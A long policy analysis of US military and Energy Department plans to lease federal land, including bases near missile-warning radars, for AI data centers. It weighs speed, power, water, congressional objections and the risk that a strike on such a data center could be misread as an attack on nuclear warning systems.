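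A local utility could not supply that much from its existing plants, so Carlyle would have to find or build other sources for most of the power. The leases will let the developers at both bases build their own power and water systems on site, according to MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers*.

The Army said in March that Fort Bliss should reach "initial operating capability", meaning a first part would be working, in fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) reported in late November that the parties had not finalized a lease, though that may have been the position in March. If Carlyle still has no lease, it has ten months to sign one, finish an environmental review, build something and switch it on. It might manage a small first building in that time, but certainly not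 three gigawatts.

#### Chemical and biological testing at Dugway

The Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons at Dugway, in the Utah desert, and the laboratories there handle dangerous material. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway had mistakenly sent live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories. A missile that hit one of Dugway's laboratories might release something harmful, and even a strike that missed them could start rumors of a release.

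Dugway is large enough that such an accident is unlikely if the Army chooses the site carefully. The base covers roughly 1,250 square miles, and the data center would take up less than two. The location matters for the same reason as at Savannah River, but the Army's March announcement did not give it.

The Army expects the first part of the Dugway data center to open in fiscal year 2029. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe with 134 enrolled members and land nearby, wants to stop the project. Tribal leaders said in August that it would use 500 megawatts and threaten their only source of water, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The Army has not described the technology it expects CyrusOne to use. In an earlier fact sheet, it said an environmental review would come before any work and the design would limit strain on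 public utilities.

### The Army turns to power

On June 15, 2026, the Army invited companies to build power plants at seven other bases, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Fort Drum in New York, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. The plants would normally sell power to the public grid, but during an outage they would supply the base instead for at least 14 days.

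In November 2026, the Army invited proposals for both power plants and data centers at nine bases: Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and depots at Blue Grass in Kentucky, Tooele in Utah and Sierra in California. Some of these bases house combat units, some train soldiers, and the depots store ammunition or equipment. None has nuclear weapons, because the Army gave up its last ones in the early 1990s.

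The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together. It will accept a power plant alone, which would still keep the base running in an emergency, but Cook reports that it will discard any proposal for a data center alone. Without its own power plant, a data center would compete with the base and its neighbors for electricity. The leases would last 25 years, half the length that the Army has discussed at Fort Bliss and Dugway, and could be extended. The developer would handle security, and the project would have to succeed without Army money. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

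Cook writes that the requirement for 14 days of backup power applies to the leased site, but Udinmwen (2026), in *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*, writes that the developer must keep the base itself running. Udinmwen's reading is more likely, since the Army's offer in June attached the same 14-day period to the bases.

The Army has a strong reason to ask for this. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. Two weeks of power from a tenant would not meet that standard, but a tenant with a large gas plant and a reliable fuel supply could presumably provide power for much longer.

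The November offer also partly responds to complaints about water. The Army told bidders to avoid drawing on aquifers, the underground sources that the Goshute fear losing, and to look first at alternatives such as reused industrial water. But it published the offer shortly after Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, had called for a pause in data center construction on public land.

### Rent in computing capacity

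The law requires tenants to pay at least fair market value for military land, in cash or in kind. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the Army would take no cash rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway. Under 50-year leases, the developers would instead give the Army "a key portion" of the computing capacity to support its "warfighting needs" and could sell the rest to commercial customers.

The Army has not published the size of its share. Even one percent of a three-gigawatt campus would be 30 megawatts, enough to run a substantial data center. The price will also be hard to judge, because land usually holds its value over 50 years, while AI chips lose most of theirs within a few years as better ones appear. If the developer promised the Army a fixed number of today's chips, that promise would soon be nearly worthless. A fixed share of the campus would keep its value only if the developer kept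 replacing the equipment.

Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worries that the developers could get the land far too cheaply. The Army's spokesperson replied that taxpayers would benefit because private companies would take the financial risk and the Army would avoid paying for its own data centers. Both could be right, because the Army might save money by not building its own data centers and still get less than the land is worth. Nobody outside the talks can check until the Army publishes the terms.

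Paying the military in computing would also entangle the data centers' commercial and military functions. According to an Army fact sheet reported by KSL, the Dugway data center would support drone swarms and "next-generation command and control", meaning the systems officers use to direct their forces. If a rival attacked the campus to stop a company from training a powerful AI model, and the Army's servers were in the same buildings, the attack would also disable computers that soldiers were using to fight or prepare to fight. American commanders would have good reason to treat it as an attack on the Army, whatever the rival had intended.

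Conversely, in a war unrelated to any dispute over AI, an enemy might strike the campus to disrupt the Army's drones and destroy a commercial company's work in the process. Putting the Army's servers in a separate building would help with both problems, though the buildings might still share a power plant, cooling water and data cables.

This kind of entanglement also occurs off military bases. The Pentagon already buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and some of it comes from commercial data centers far from any base. Moving the Army's work from one of those to Fort Bliss would only change which data center is entangled.

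The Air Force's tenants would have much weaker ties to military computing. The service wants payment in cash or other benefits, and the Edwards page mentions improvements to base gyms and chapels. Any part of the Air Force that wants computing time must negotiate for it separately. A strike on a data center at Edwards might therefore destroy no military computing.

### A claim on the developer's power

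In its October 2025 notice, the Air Force also demanded that tenants give it the "first right of refusal" to any power generated on the site. According to the Edwards page, this right applies during a grid outage. A right of first refusal normally lets the holder buy something before anyone else can. If a storm or an attack cut off the public grid, the base could claim power from the developer's plant ahead of the data center's own customers.

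A company that promises its customers uninterrupted service might dislike that term, but the conflict should be rare because most bases need much less electricity than a large data center, so one plant could often supply both. The Air Force could also choose whether to use the power, whereas the Army's November terms would require the developer to provide it. An Air Force base could treat the tenant's plant as an extra and keep its own generators, while an Army base with a guaranteed 14-day supply next door might let its generators age.

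A base that uses a developer's gas plant only for backup needs it only when the public grid fails. If a rival destroyed the plant on an ordinary day, the data center would lose power, but the base would still get electricity from the grid. A limited strike that spared the grid would therefore do little immediate harm to the base, unless the base normally bought its power from the developer.

However, officers at the base could not be sure that the attacker would leave the grid alone. An enemy planning to black out a base would want to destroy its backup supply first, or at the same time, so the loss of the plant could look like the start of a larger attack. This concern would be greatest at Clear, where electricity powers the warning radars. The Air Force could avoid it there by giving the radars a backup supply independent of the tenant.

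### Objections in Congress

Pettyjohn also complained that under the Air Force's plan, the government might never regain control of the land. The leases would run for 50 years, although the leasing law lets a service keep the right to revoke them.

In June 2026, Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, tried to make the Pentagon address such questions before it built anything. His proposed *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), the annual defense policy bill, would require a certification for commercial data centers on military land. The certification would cover foreign companies of concern, the vetting of workers and any costs to the Pentagon. The department would also have to report whether it was considering a "kick out" clause, which would let it remove a data center that threatened military readiness, national security or a nearby community's water and power.

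The House Armed Services Committee considered the bill on June 4. It rejected Democratic amendments on data centers before approving the bill 44 to 12, according to E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*. It is not clear whether Garamendi's amendment was among those rejected.

The committee did accept a Republican restriction, an amendment by Representative Cory Mills of Florida to keep Chinese components out of data centers on military bases, as Quesada (2026) reported in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*. Mills was worried about foreign influence over American bases. A hidden flaw in a component could let an enemy disable a data center without a missile strike.

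Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) reported that on June 5 a senior Army official told reporters that two proposals to limit Chinese equipment could make the data centers difficult to build, because American manufacturers do not yet make some of the necessary parts. One of the proposals was probably Mills's amendment. The official may well have been right about the supply of parts, but the Army has promoted the data centers as a way to strengthen national security, and it was asking Congress to accept Chinese equipment in them so that companies could build them sooner.

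Later that month, the House Appropriations Committee added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The committee rejected a Democratic amendment that would have triggered an investigation, then approved the bill 34 to 27. Both bills still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

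## The case for federal land: speed, power and military demand

Supporters of the program argue that the government already owns suitable land. The nuclear sites and many of the bases are large tracts with roads, water and power lines. When the Department of Energy chose its first four sites, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called them "uniquely positioned to host data centers as well as power generation". A developer who wants 1,000 acres of private land may have to buy it from several families and then persuade a county zoning board, while Carlyle can get more than that from a single landlord at Fort Bliss. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, said in April that the Army wanted to build there because the base had so much unused land and El Paso already had water and electricity infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

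The Energy Department can also offer nuclear expertise, since its laboratories have designed and run reactors for decades. That expertise may matter more in the 2030s than it does now, because the developers at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River all plan to start with natural gas. An Army official also told reporters that gas turbines were the "most likely" choice at Fort Bliss.

The government's costs look low, since the U.S. Army says its tenants would build the data centers "at no upfront cost to taxpayers". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army". The bases would also gain backup power. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) explains that the Army will not evaluate a proposal in its November offer unless it includes the 14 days of emergency power, and favors developers who can supply up to 90 days.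 Neighbors might benefit as well, because developers could sell surplus electricity to local grids, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Advocates also say the country needs more data centers to keep up with China, according to Cook. Robert Moriarty, an Air Force installations official, called them "crucial for America to remain at the forefront of innovation", AVweb reported. KKR, which co-owns the Dugway developer, argued that the AI race will depend largely on "who can build the infrastructure fastest". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued for "special compute zones", areas where federal agencies would make it easier to build very large data centers.

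Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, also argued that the military has to protect the servers it relies on and that bases are a good place to do it.

### Federal land brings federal review

Speed is the easiest of these claims to test, and federal land starts at a disadvantage. Leasing federal land is a federal decision, so the National Environmental Policy Act applies, according to the National Law Review. The Army and the Air Force say they will finish the environmental review before signing a lease. A company that buys farmland and builds its own gas plant may need only state and local permits, unless it fills in a wetland or takes federal money.

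The law allows three levels of review. The longest is an environmental impact statement. In 2023, Congress limited it to two years. An environmental assessment, limited to one year, is a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. A categorical exclusion is the quickest, because the agency has already decided that projects of that type rarely do significant harm.

In his July 2025 order, Trump tried to move data centers toward the quickest level of review. He sought new exclusions, told agencies to do a single study of how common construction work affects endangered species, covering ten years of projects, and asked the Army to consider a standard permit for data center work in streams and wetlands. He also told agencies to presume that federal aid does not trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. That mostly helps projects on private land, because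 a lease of federal land can trigger a review even if the developer pays for everything.

An exclusion would be hard to defend in court for a three-gigawatt campus with its own gas plant, and the Army does not seem to be relying on one at Fort Bliss. Representative Veronica Escobar (2026), a Democrat who represents El Paso, wrote in May in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* that the Army expected to begin the review almost as soon as it signed a term sheet, an outline of the deal, and to finish before the end of the year. She thought this was too fast for a serious study. She added that the Army still called the plans for power and water too preliminary to discuss. Until the power plant is designed, nobody can estimate its pollution, which is a problem for the Army as well as for residents.

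### Fort Bliss and its private neighbors

Companies are planning or building three huge data centers in the El Paso area: Oracle's Project Jupiter on private land in southern New Mexico, Meta's campus in northeast El Paso, and one at Fort Bliss. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* reported in October 2026 that the first two were under construction, while the Fort Bliss data center was still a plan.

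Jupiter is the closer match in size. Its fuel-cell power plant could produce up to 2.45 gigawatts, compared with the three gigawatts Fort Bliss would need. By early September nearly 3,700 people had worked on Jupiter's construction, according to Oracle, while Carlyle did not yet have a lease.

Jupiter's developers probably had a head start, since the Army did not ask for proposals until the winter of 2025–26. New Mexico also helped by passing a law in 2025 that lets large projects generate their own electricity from gas without meeting the state's renewable energy rules, and the county gave the project tax incentives. A friendly state and county can therefore offer much of what the federal program promises, without a federal lease.

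Fitzgerald said the Army was aiming for about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027. That date is slightly later than the Army's March announcement suggested, and 100 megawatts is only about 3% of the full project. He expected the full campus to be running by 2029, when it would need slightly more power than all of El Paso Electric's plants can generate.

The Air Force and Energy Department projects are also behind their original schedules. SB Energy's decision to put most of its Portsmouth campus on private land is probably the best evidence of what developers prefer, although the unfinished nuclear cleanup may explain that choice better than the lease terms do.

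Supporters can fairly reply that the Army selects developers quickly. It chose Carlyle and CyrusOne in about a month, and by September it had conditionally awarded leases at six of the seven bases where it had sought power plants in June, according to Holland & Knight. The developer then has to negotiate the lease, get through the review, and find customers and power, all of which takes longer.

Having one landlord can also be a disadvantage if it won't bargain. Under the Army's November offer, developers cannot negotiate the main lease terms or use the land as security for a loan. The Army will also generally reject financing that restricts its right to end the lease. A bank might hesitate to lend billions of dollars for a building on those terms. The National Law Review calls the results of the 2025 offers "mixed" and says developers seemed wary of federal leasing restrictions, environmental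 reviews and base security rules when they could find comparable private sites.

### Local opposition could change the comparison

Those private sites are getting harder to find. Cook reports that in an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, and that opposition had grown sharply in about four months. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted nearly $64 billion in projects that developers had delayed or canceled after local protests, according to Task & Purpose. State Representative Sarah Silva supported Jupiter at first but now says she would support a moratorium.

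This gives supporters a better argument than they had in 2025. States and counties may have little authority over some bases, so a developer there could avoid a local ban or a long zoning fight. Even if building on federal land is slower than building on the best private site, it is useful if it is faster than building on the private sites still available, which may be poor in a few years.

The argument about China would also be stronger if the program produced data centers that no county would accept. If Carlyle would otherwise have built the same data center on a Texas ranch, moving it to Fort Bliss adds nothing to the country's total computing power. A data center that no county would accept does add to that total, provided the developer can also find electricity for it. So far there is little evidence that the program has produced any such data centers.

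Opponents can still slow a project on a base through Congress or the courts. At Fort Bliss, the proposed site is beside the base fence and close to homes. Army representatives told Escobar that sites farther inside could interfere with training and testing. She doubted this because the base is larger than Rhode Island. If the Army is right, much of the empty land that makes bases look attractive isn't available, and the "buffer" between a data center and its neighbors may be small.

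Residents also worry about water. The Army rated El Paso's water risk "extremely high" in its own request for proposals, and the base's wells draw on the aquifer that is the city's main water source. Fitzgerald promised that the data center would be "water neutral", which normally means replacing as much water as it uses, but The Texas Tribune could not find out how it would do this. Army officials also said the project would not affect local water or electric bills. In its announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*, the Army said the developers' own power and water systems would work "without burdening public systems". That is plausible for electricity if Carlyle builds a separate power plant, but less plausible for water, because a private well would draw on the same aquifer as the city.

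El Paso might gain some tax revenue in return. State and local governments cannot tax the federal land, but the leasing law lets them tax the tenant's interest in it. The amount would depend partly on whether Carlyle or the Army ends up owning the buildings.

### How much computing would the military get?

Fitzgerald argued that future wars will depend on processing "massive amounts of data" and that the Army must put the computers somewhere. The Army probably needs more computing for drones, simulations and intelligence, but that doesn't mean it needs a commercial data center on a base.

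Most of the program would give the military no guaranteed computing. Among the 19 bases on offer, the Army has said it will take computing as rent only at Fort Bliss and Dugway. Breaking Defense noted that projects at the Air Force's first five bases can qualify without a direct connection to national defense. In its November offer, the Army prefers data centers secure enough for Top Secret work but does not promise to buy any of their capacity. Developers would have to find other customers for these expensive buildings, perhaps intelligence agencies or defense contractors.

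At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity and the military would have a more secure portion. The Army's share could be very small if Carlyle paid only the legal minimum, which is the land's fair market rent. If the desert there is worth $100,000 an acre, which is only a guess, and rents for 6% of its value, Carlyle would owe about $8 million a year. Judging by the announced cost of the Paducah project, a megawatt of AI computing costs about $55 million to build and equip. Most of that pays for chips and other equipment that might last five years, so each megawatt would cost very roughly $9 million a year, including electricity. The rent would therefore cover about one megawatt out of 3,000 for the Army.

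Carlyle would have to pay about 30 times that rent to give the Army even 1% of the campus. It might agree if building on a base saved enough time, since a year's delay to a three-gigawatt campus would cost far more. The Army's share, if it is ever published, will also be good evidence about whether building on a base is faster, because its size would suggest how much more valuable developers find the land than sites elsewhere.

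An ordinary cloud contract could probably supply most of what the Army describes. The Pentagon's existing cloud suppliers also offer separate systems for classified work. Taylor said the Fort Bliss data center could hold the military's database of soldiers' pay, for example, but that database is already in the cloud. Drones in the Pacific would gain little from servers in Utah instead of a commercial data center in Virginia.

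The lease has two advantages over a cloud contract. The Army could receive computing without asking Congress for the money each year. A guaranteed share would also protect the Army if chips became so scarce that commercial customers outbid it. But the government could also get that protection by reserving capacity in a private data center off base under a long contract.

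## The case against: a strike on compute would hit more than compute

Critics of the land program draw on research into inadvertent escalation that began during the Cold War.

### How a conventional attack can lead to nuclear war

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen examined NATO's northern flank, where the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines in a conventional war. Some of those submarines carried nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union kept for retaliation. If the Navy sank them while trying to protect Atlantic shipping, Soviet leaders might have feared losing their nuclear forces and used them while they still could.

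Posen developed the argument in his book *Inadvertent escalation* (1991), a study of the opposing forces in Europe in the 1980s. He argued that ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air could create pressure to escalate, even without an accident or a leader who preferred nuclear war.

James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) examines the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Many of these are "dual-use", meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional operations. American warning satellites, for example, look for nuclear missiles aimed at the United States and also help missile defenses in Europe prepare for conventional ones. Acton told the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear risks, that Russia might attack those satellites to get its conventional missiles past the defenses. Such an attack would look to Washington like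 preparation for nuclear war, according to Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a second danger, the "damage-limitation window". If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy many of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, and it would need good sensors and communications to find them. Officials who saw those systems under attack might feel they had to act at once or lose the chance. In a later preface, Acton stressed that such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. He worried that leaders might not know this, or might be reluctant to give up the option anyway.

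A third danger is "crisis instability", in which a country fears losing its nuclear weapons. Posen saw this danger in the hunt for Soviet submarines. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) considered it mainly a Russian and Chinese problem, because the United States was unlikely to fear that either country could disarm it. An attack on an American data center is therefore more likely to cause trouble by seeming to threaten warning or communications.

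Posen and Acton were writing about submarines, satellites and radars, which a country needs to retaliate. Their reasoning applies easily to a data center beside a warning radar but less well to one beside a plant that makes tritium. Critics who treat every nuclear site alike extend it too far.

Governments can also create entanglement without meaning to. In *Entanglement* (2017), by Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, the Russian contributors wrote that Russia keeps nuclear and conventional forces at the same bases for economic and administrative reasons, not to protect the conventional ones. American officials have likewise chosen data center sites mainly for their land and power lines.

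### Three ways a strike could spread

#### Collateral damage

A weapon aimed at the data center could damage something else. A typical cruise missile carries about 1,000 pounds of explosive, enough to wreck ordinary buildings within tens of yards and break windows several hundred yards away. A large AI campus has many buildings, so an attacker who wanted to destroy all the chips would need many missiles, and each one could miss.

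An attacker could use fewer missiles by aiming at the power supply. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also attack. In Alaska, the Department of the Air Force expected developers to build power generation and fuel storage along with their data centers, according to its *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*. A strike could set the stored fuel on fire, and the fire could spread well beyond the area damaged by the explosion.

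A stray missile or a fire could hit other tenants as well as the tritium buildings at Savannah River and the laboratories at Dugway. Holland & Knight reports that companies already lease land at Pine Bluff Arsenal and Tooele Army Depot for critical minerals projects. A miss there might damage another industry the Army is trying to build up.

#### Misreading

A defender can also mistake the target of an attack. Acton and colleagues give the example of American forces hunting submarines near China. Chinese officers might be unable to tell whether the Americans were after ordinary attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. Similarly, if a missile were heading for a base with both a data center and a radar, American officers would have trouble telling which one it was meant to hit.

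Even if both sides know the target, they may disagree about how serious the attack was. The Chinese contributors to the 2017 Carnegie volume discussed a possible Chinese strike on THAAD, an American missile defense system in South Korea. Acton and colleagues explain that China would regard the strike as justified and expect a restrained response, while American leaders would probably see it as extremely provocative. A government that destroyed one data center to stop one AI project might likewise think it had been restrained.

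Defenders could make the same mistake about a cyberattack. Code that a rival planted only to gather information can look like a weapon to the people who find it. If engineers found foreign code in the controls of a tenant's power plant, they might not know whether the intruder wanted to watch the data center, disable it or black out the base.

#### Dependence

An attack on a data center would harm a base that relies on its power or computers, even if every missile hit its target and everyone understood the reason for the attack. In its November offer, the Army deliberately creates this link by requiring emergency power. The Army also said in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* that the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects will "enhance computational capability for the warfighter". After that announcement, an attacker could hardly claim to have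 thought either data center was purely commercial.

The link in Alaska is looser. Under the Air Force's solicitation, the government "may purchase" services from the data centers, according to ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom with New Data Center Push* (2026). An attack on the computers would not directly harm the military unless the government had bought those services. If it did buy them, the military's reliance could grow over the years without any change to the lease, and a rival might not know how much the military relied on them.

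### An attack at Clear, step by step

Misreading a strike would be most dangerous at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, which has watched for missiles since 1961. The original radars were meant to detect and track missiles fired at the United States, Canada or Britain and help commanders judge the attack, according to *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) at Clear*, a government description of the equipment. Newer radars now do that work, and one helps missile defenses distinguish warheads from decoys.

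No data center exists at Clear yet. *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026) reported that the Alaskan projects were still only plans in September 2026. But suppose a company builds one, and a rival government comes to believe the company is training a model there that would give the United States a decisive military lead. During a political crisis, the rival fires two ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at the data center. The rival does not want to damage the radars.

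American satellites would detect the heat of the launches almost immediately. Radars, perhaps including Clear's own, would then track the missiles, and officers would learn that two warheads were heading for central Alaska. They would have less than half an hour before impact. They could not tell from the tracks whether the warheads were nuclear, and early in the flight the predicted impact area would probably be too large to tell whether the target was the data center or the radars.

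Officers would have to guess the strike's purpose. The rival might be attacking the AI project, weakening American missile defenses for a regional war, or trying to blind the United States before a nuclear attack. American planners have long had reason to consider the last two. In the Carnegie volume, the Russian contributors judged that conventional strikes on warning radars in Alaska were "feasible but potentially escalatory". By contrast, no government is known to have bombed a data center to stop it from training an AI model, though Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 for other reasons.

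Suppose the missiles land and one of the radars stops working. Officials in Washington might believe a nuclear attack was coming, which would be Acton's misinterpreted warning. Or they might think an attack unlikely but fear losing more sensors. In either case, Acton and colleagues expect that they would try to protect their remaining systems, possibly by attacking the weapons that threatened those systems, deep inside the rival's territory. They might also make nuclear threats. The Trump administration's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on command and warning systems.

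The rival might have expected to lose one of its own data centers in return. Instead it would see American bombers going on alert, or missiles landing on its territory, and might begin moving its nuclear weapons out of their bases to protect them. American officers could mistake that for preparation to launch.

#### Facts that could correct the mistake

Several facts would suggest that a strike was limited, but officers would not learn them all at once, and each has an innocent and a threatening explanation.

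| Fact | When officers would know | Sign of a limited strike | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of missiles | Minutes after launch | Two missiles instead of hundreds | A few would be enough to blind a radar |
| Type of warhead | On impact | No nuclear explosion | A conventional strike could come before a nuclear one |
| Distance from the radars | Soon after impact | Craters at the data center, with the radars working | The missiles might have missed the radars |
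| Other warning systems | Throughout | Satellites and distant radars still working | A second wave might be coming |
| The rival's nuclear forces | Before and after | No unusual movement | The rival might move them because it fears retaliation |

After impact, the distance between the data center and the radar would probably be the most useful evidence of the intended target. Two accurate hits on a data center three miles from an undamaged radar would be hard to mistake for an attack on the radar. The evidence would be much less clear if the data center were 300 yards away or the radar had lost power. It would also help to know whether other warning systems were still working, because a country planning a nuclear attack would gain little by disabling one radar station and leaving the satellites intact.

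The United States also requires two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radars, to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. This rule protects against a faulty satellite or a computer error, but it does less to help officers interpret a real explosion at a warning station. If Clear's radars were disabled, it might also be harder to confirm the next missile.

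The rival could call Washington and say that it had attacked only the data center. The call would be worth making, but Washington could not rely on it, because a government about to launch a nuclear attack would have good reason to say the same thing.

The United States therefore seems very unlikely to retaliate with nuclear weapons for two conventional missiles. More plausibly, each side would raise its alert level in response to the other for several hours, and a serious mistake would be more likely during that time.

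Some of this danger would exist even if the data center were on private land 50 miles away. Officers would still see two ballistic missiles heading for Alaska without knowing what the warheads contained. Co-location would add little to their fear during the flight. It would matter more after impact, because officers might not be able to tell from a crater at Clear that the radars were not the target, as they quickly could from a crater on private land.

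If the attack used low-flying cruise missiles, almost all of the difference would come after impact. Clear's radars are designed to watch for missiles high above the Earth, so officers there might learn of the attack only from the explosion. They would then have no flight path to study, and their warning station would already be damaged.

### A theory that depends on limited strikes

The best-known explanation of why a government would take such a risk to stop an AI project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale. They argue that any country about to build AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

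The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centers are easy to sabotage.

In mutual assured destruction, the punishment for a nuclear attack is the ruin of the attacker's country. Under MAIM, a country that races for dominance should lose only its AI project. The theory therefore depends on keeping attacks limited, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree on an "escalation ladder", a list of hostile acts in order of severity. Their example, from mildest to most severe, is:

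1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Secret sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centers at once, or threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks could be enough. They also want each government to publicize its readiness to carry out such attacks, so that nobody misreads one and escalates needlessly.

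Co-location would make the ladder much harder to use. In the Clear example, the rival intends a physical attack on a data center, but American officers see it as a threat to the country's missile warning, and such a threat belongs on the top rung. Even if the two governments had agreed on the ladder beforehand, they could still disagree about which rung the attack was on.

Even a cyberattack, which is meant to be milder than a missile strike, could hit more than compute at an Army base that relies on its tenant for emergency power. An attack on the tenant's power plant during a public grid failure could black out the base, which has nothing to do with AI.

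#### Far from cities, but close to the radars

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city. They compare this to the Cold War practice of putting missile silos and command posts far from large populations. Clear, Dugway and the Idaho laboratory all fit this advice. But governments often put radars, germ laboratories and reactors in remote places too, so a developer who follows the advice by leasing federal land may end up beside one of them. The sites at Davis-Monthan and Fort Bliss are not remote.

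A better rule would be to build far from cities and from anything a country needs to fight or detect a nuclear war. Plenty of private land meets both conditions. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of new American data centers are planned for rural areas, including a 7.2-gigawatt campus on 13,000 acres in Montana. This suggests that companies can find remote land without leasing it from the military. Montana also has nuclear missile silos, however, so a private developer there would still need to check how close a site is to them.

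#### Would anyone really attack?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a world similar to the one MAIM describes, in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. It rates the risk of war there as high and calls for research on whether sabotage would lead to escalation. The rating is a judgment, and it comes from critics of advanced AI. Their institute campaigns against building AI smarter than people, and they would prefer an international halt to advanced AI development. But if they are right that sabotage could easily escalate even at ordinary data centers, putting some data centers beside warning radars would increase the danger.

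The case against co-location is weaker if no government would dare to bomb a data center in the United States, because it then matters much less what is nearby. Vogt and Kollars think that a location inside a large country protects data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A missile strike anywhere on American soil would be an act of war, so a rival would probably try hacking or sabotage first. The Clear example is therefore unlikely, but its consequences could be severe enough to deserve attention anyway.

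### How much the replies answer

Defenders of the program can point out that nobody launches or commands nuclear weapons from the Energy Department's sites, which is a good answer to the fear that an attack there would be misread. If an attack destroyed the tritium plant at Savannah River, American warheads would weaken over years, but the submarines at sea could still retaliate the same day. A president would have time to find out what the attacker had meant to hit. The pressures that Posen and Acton describe come from the fear of losing weapons or warning within hours, and losing a production plant would cause little of that fear.

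An attack on a nuclear weapons plant could still lead to war, because the public would be furious and might demand a harsh response. But leaders would have fairly good information when choosing that war. The reply also does not resolve the concern that a missile could hit the wrong building and cause contamination, and it does not apply to Clear.

The best answer to concerns about collateral damage is that many sites are large. A few miles of open land would protect a weapons plant even if a missile missed the data center by a mile. Distance also helps investigators work out the target afterwards, though it helps little while the missile is in flight. It cannot protect a base that gets its electricity from the data center's power plant.

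Accurate weapons offer a similar but weaker protection. A missile that can hit a chosen building should spare its neighbors, but a defended base might jam its navigation or shoot it down, and the wreckage would fall nearby. Accuracy also makes misreading more likely in one respect. Acton and colleagues list precise conventional weapons among the threats to warning radars, because an attacker no longer needs a nuclear warhead to destroy one. An officer at Clear who knew the incoming missiles were accurate and conventional would still have good reason to fear for the radars.

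None of these replies addresses the bases' dependence on tenants for power. A hacker can shut down a power plant without a missile, so accuracy and distance don't matter. The Army also plans to rely on tenants for emergency power at bases that have no nuclear role. Losing a tenant's plant would usually do modest harm as long as the public grid kept working, and this danger would be the easiest of the three to prevent. The Army could maintain its own generators, although it would have to keep paying for equipment that the tenant's plant might otherwise replace.

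## The case for co-location as a tripwire

The confusion that would make a strike on Clear dangerous could also deter a rival from attempting one. A government might want to stop an American AI project without starting a war with the United States. It might accept the likely consequences of bombing a data center in an ordinary business park. But if the data center were beside a missile-warning radar, it could not predict the consequences, so a cautious government would not attack it.

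American officials have defended the program on the grounds of land, power and speed, so anyone defending it as a tripwire has to argue from Cold War theory. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to deter one another, but they recommend something close to the opposite of a tripwire. They favor formal understandings not to fortify large data centers, so that each side's AI projects stay vulnerable to the other's sabotage.

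### Schelling's threat and the Berlin garrison

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a government could threaten a nuclear war that it would never deliberately start. It could make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by creating a real risk of war that it does not fully control, then leaving the other side to decide whether to run that risk. Schelling later compared this to two climbers who share a rope near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but either can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, because he might slip.

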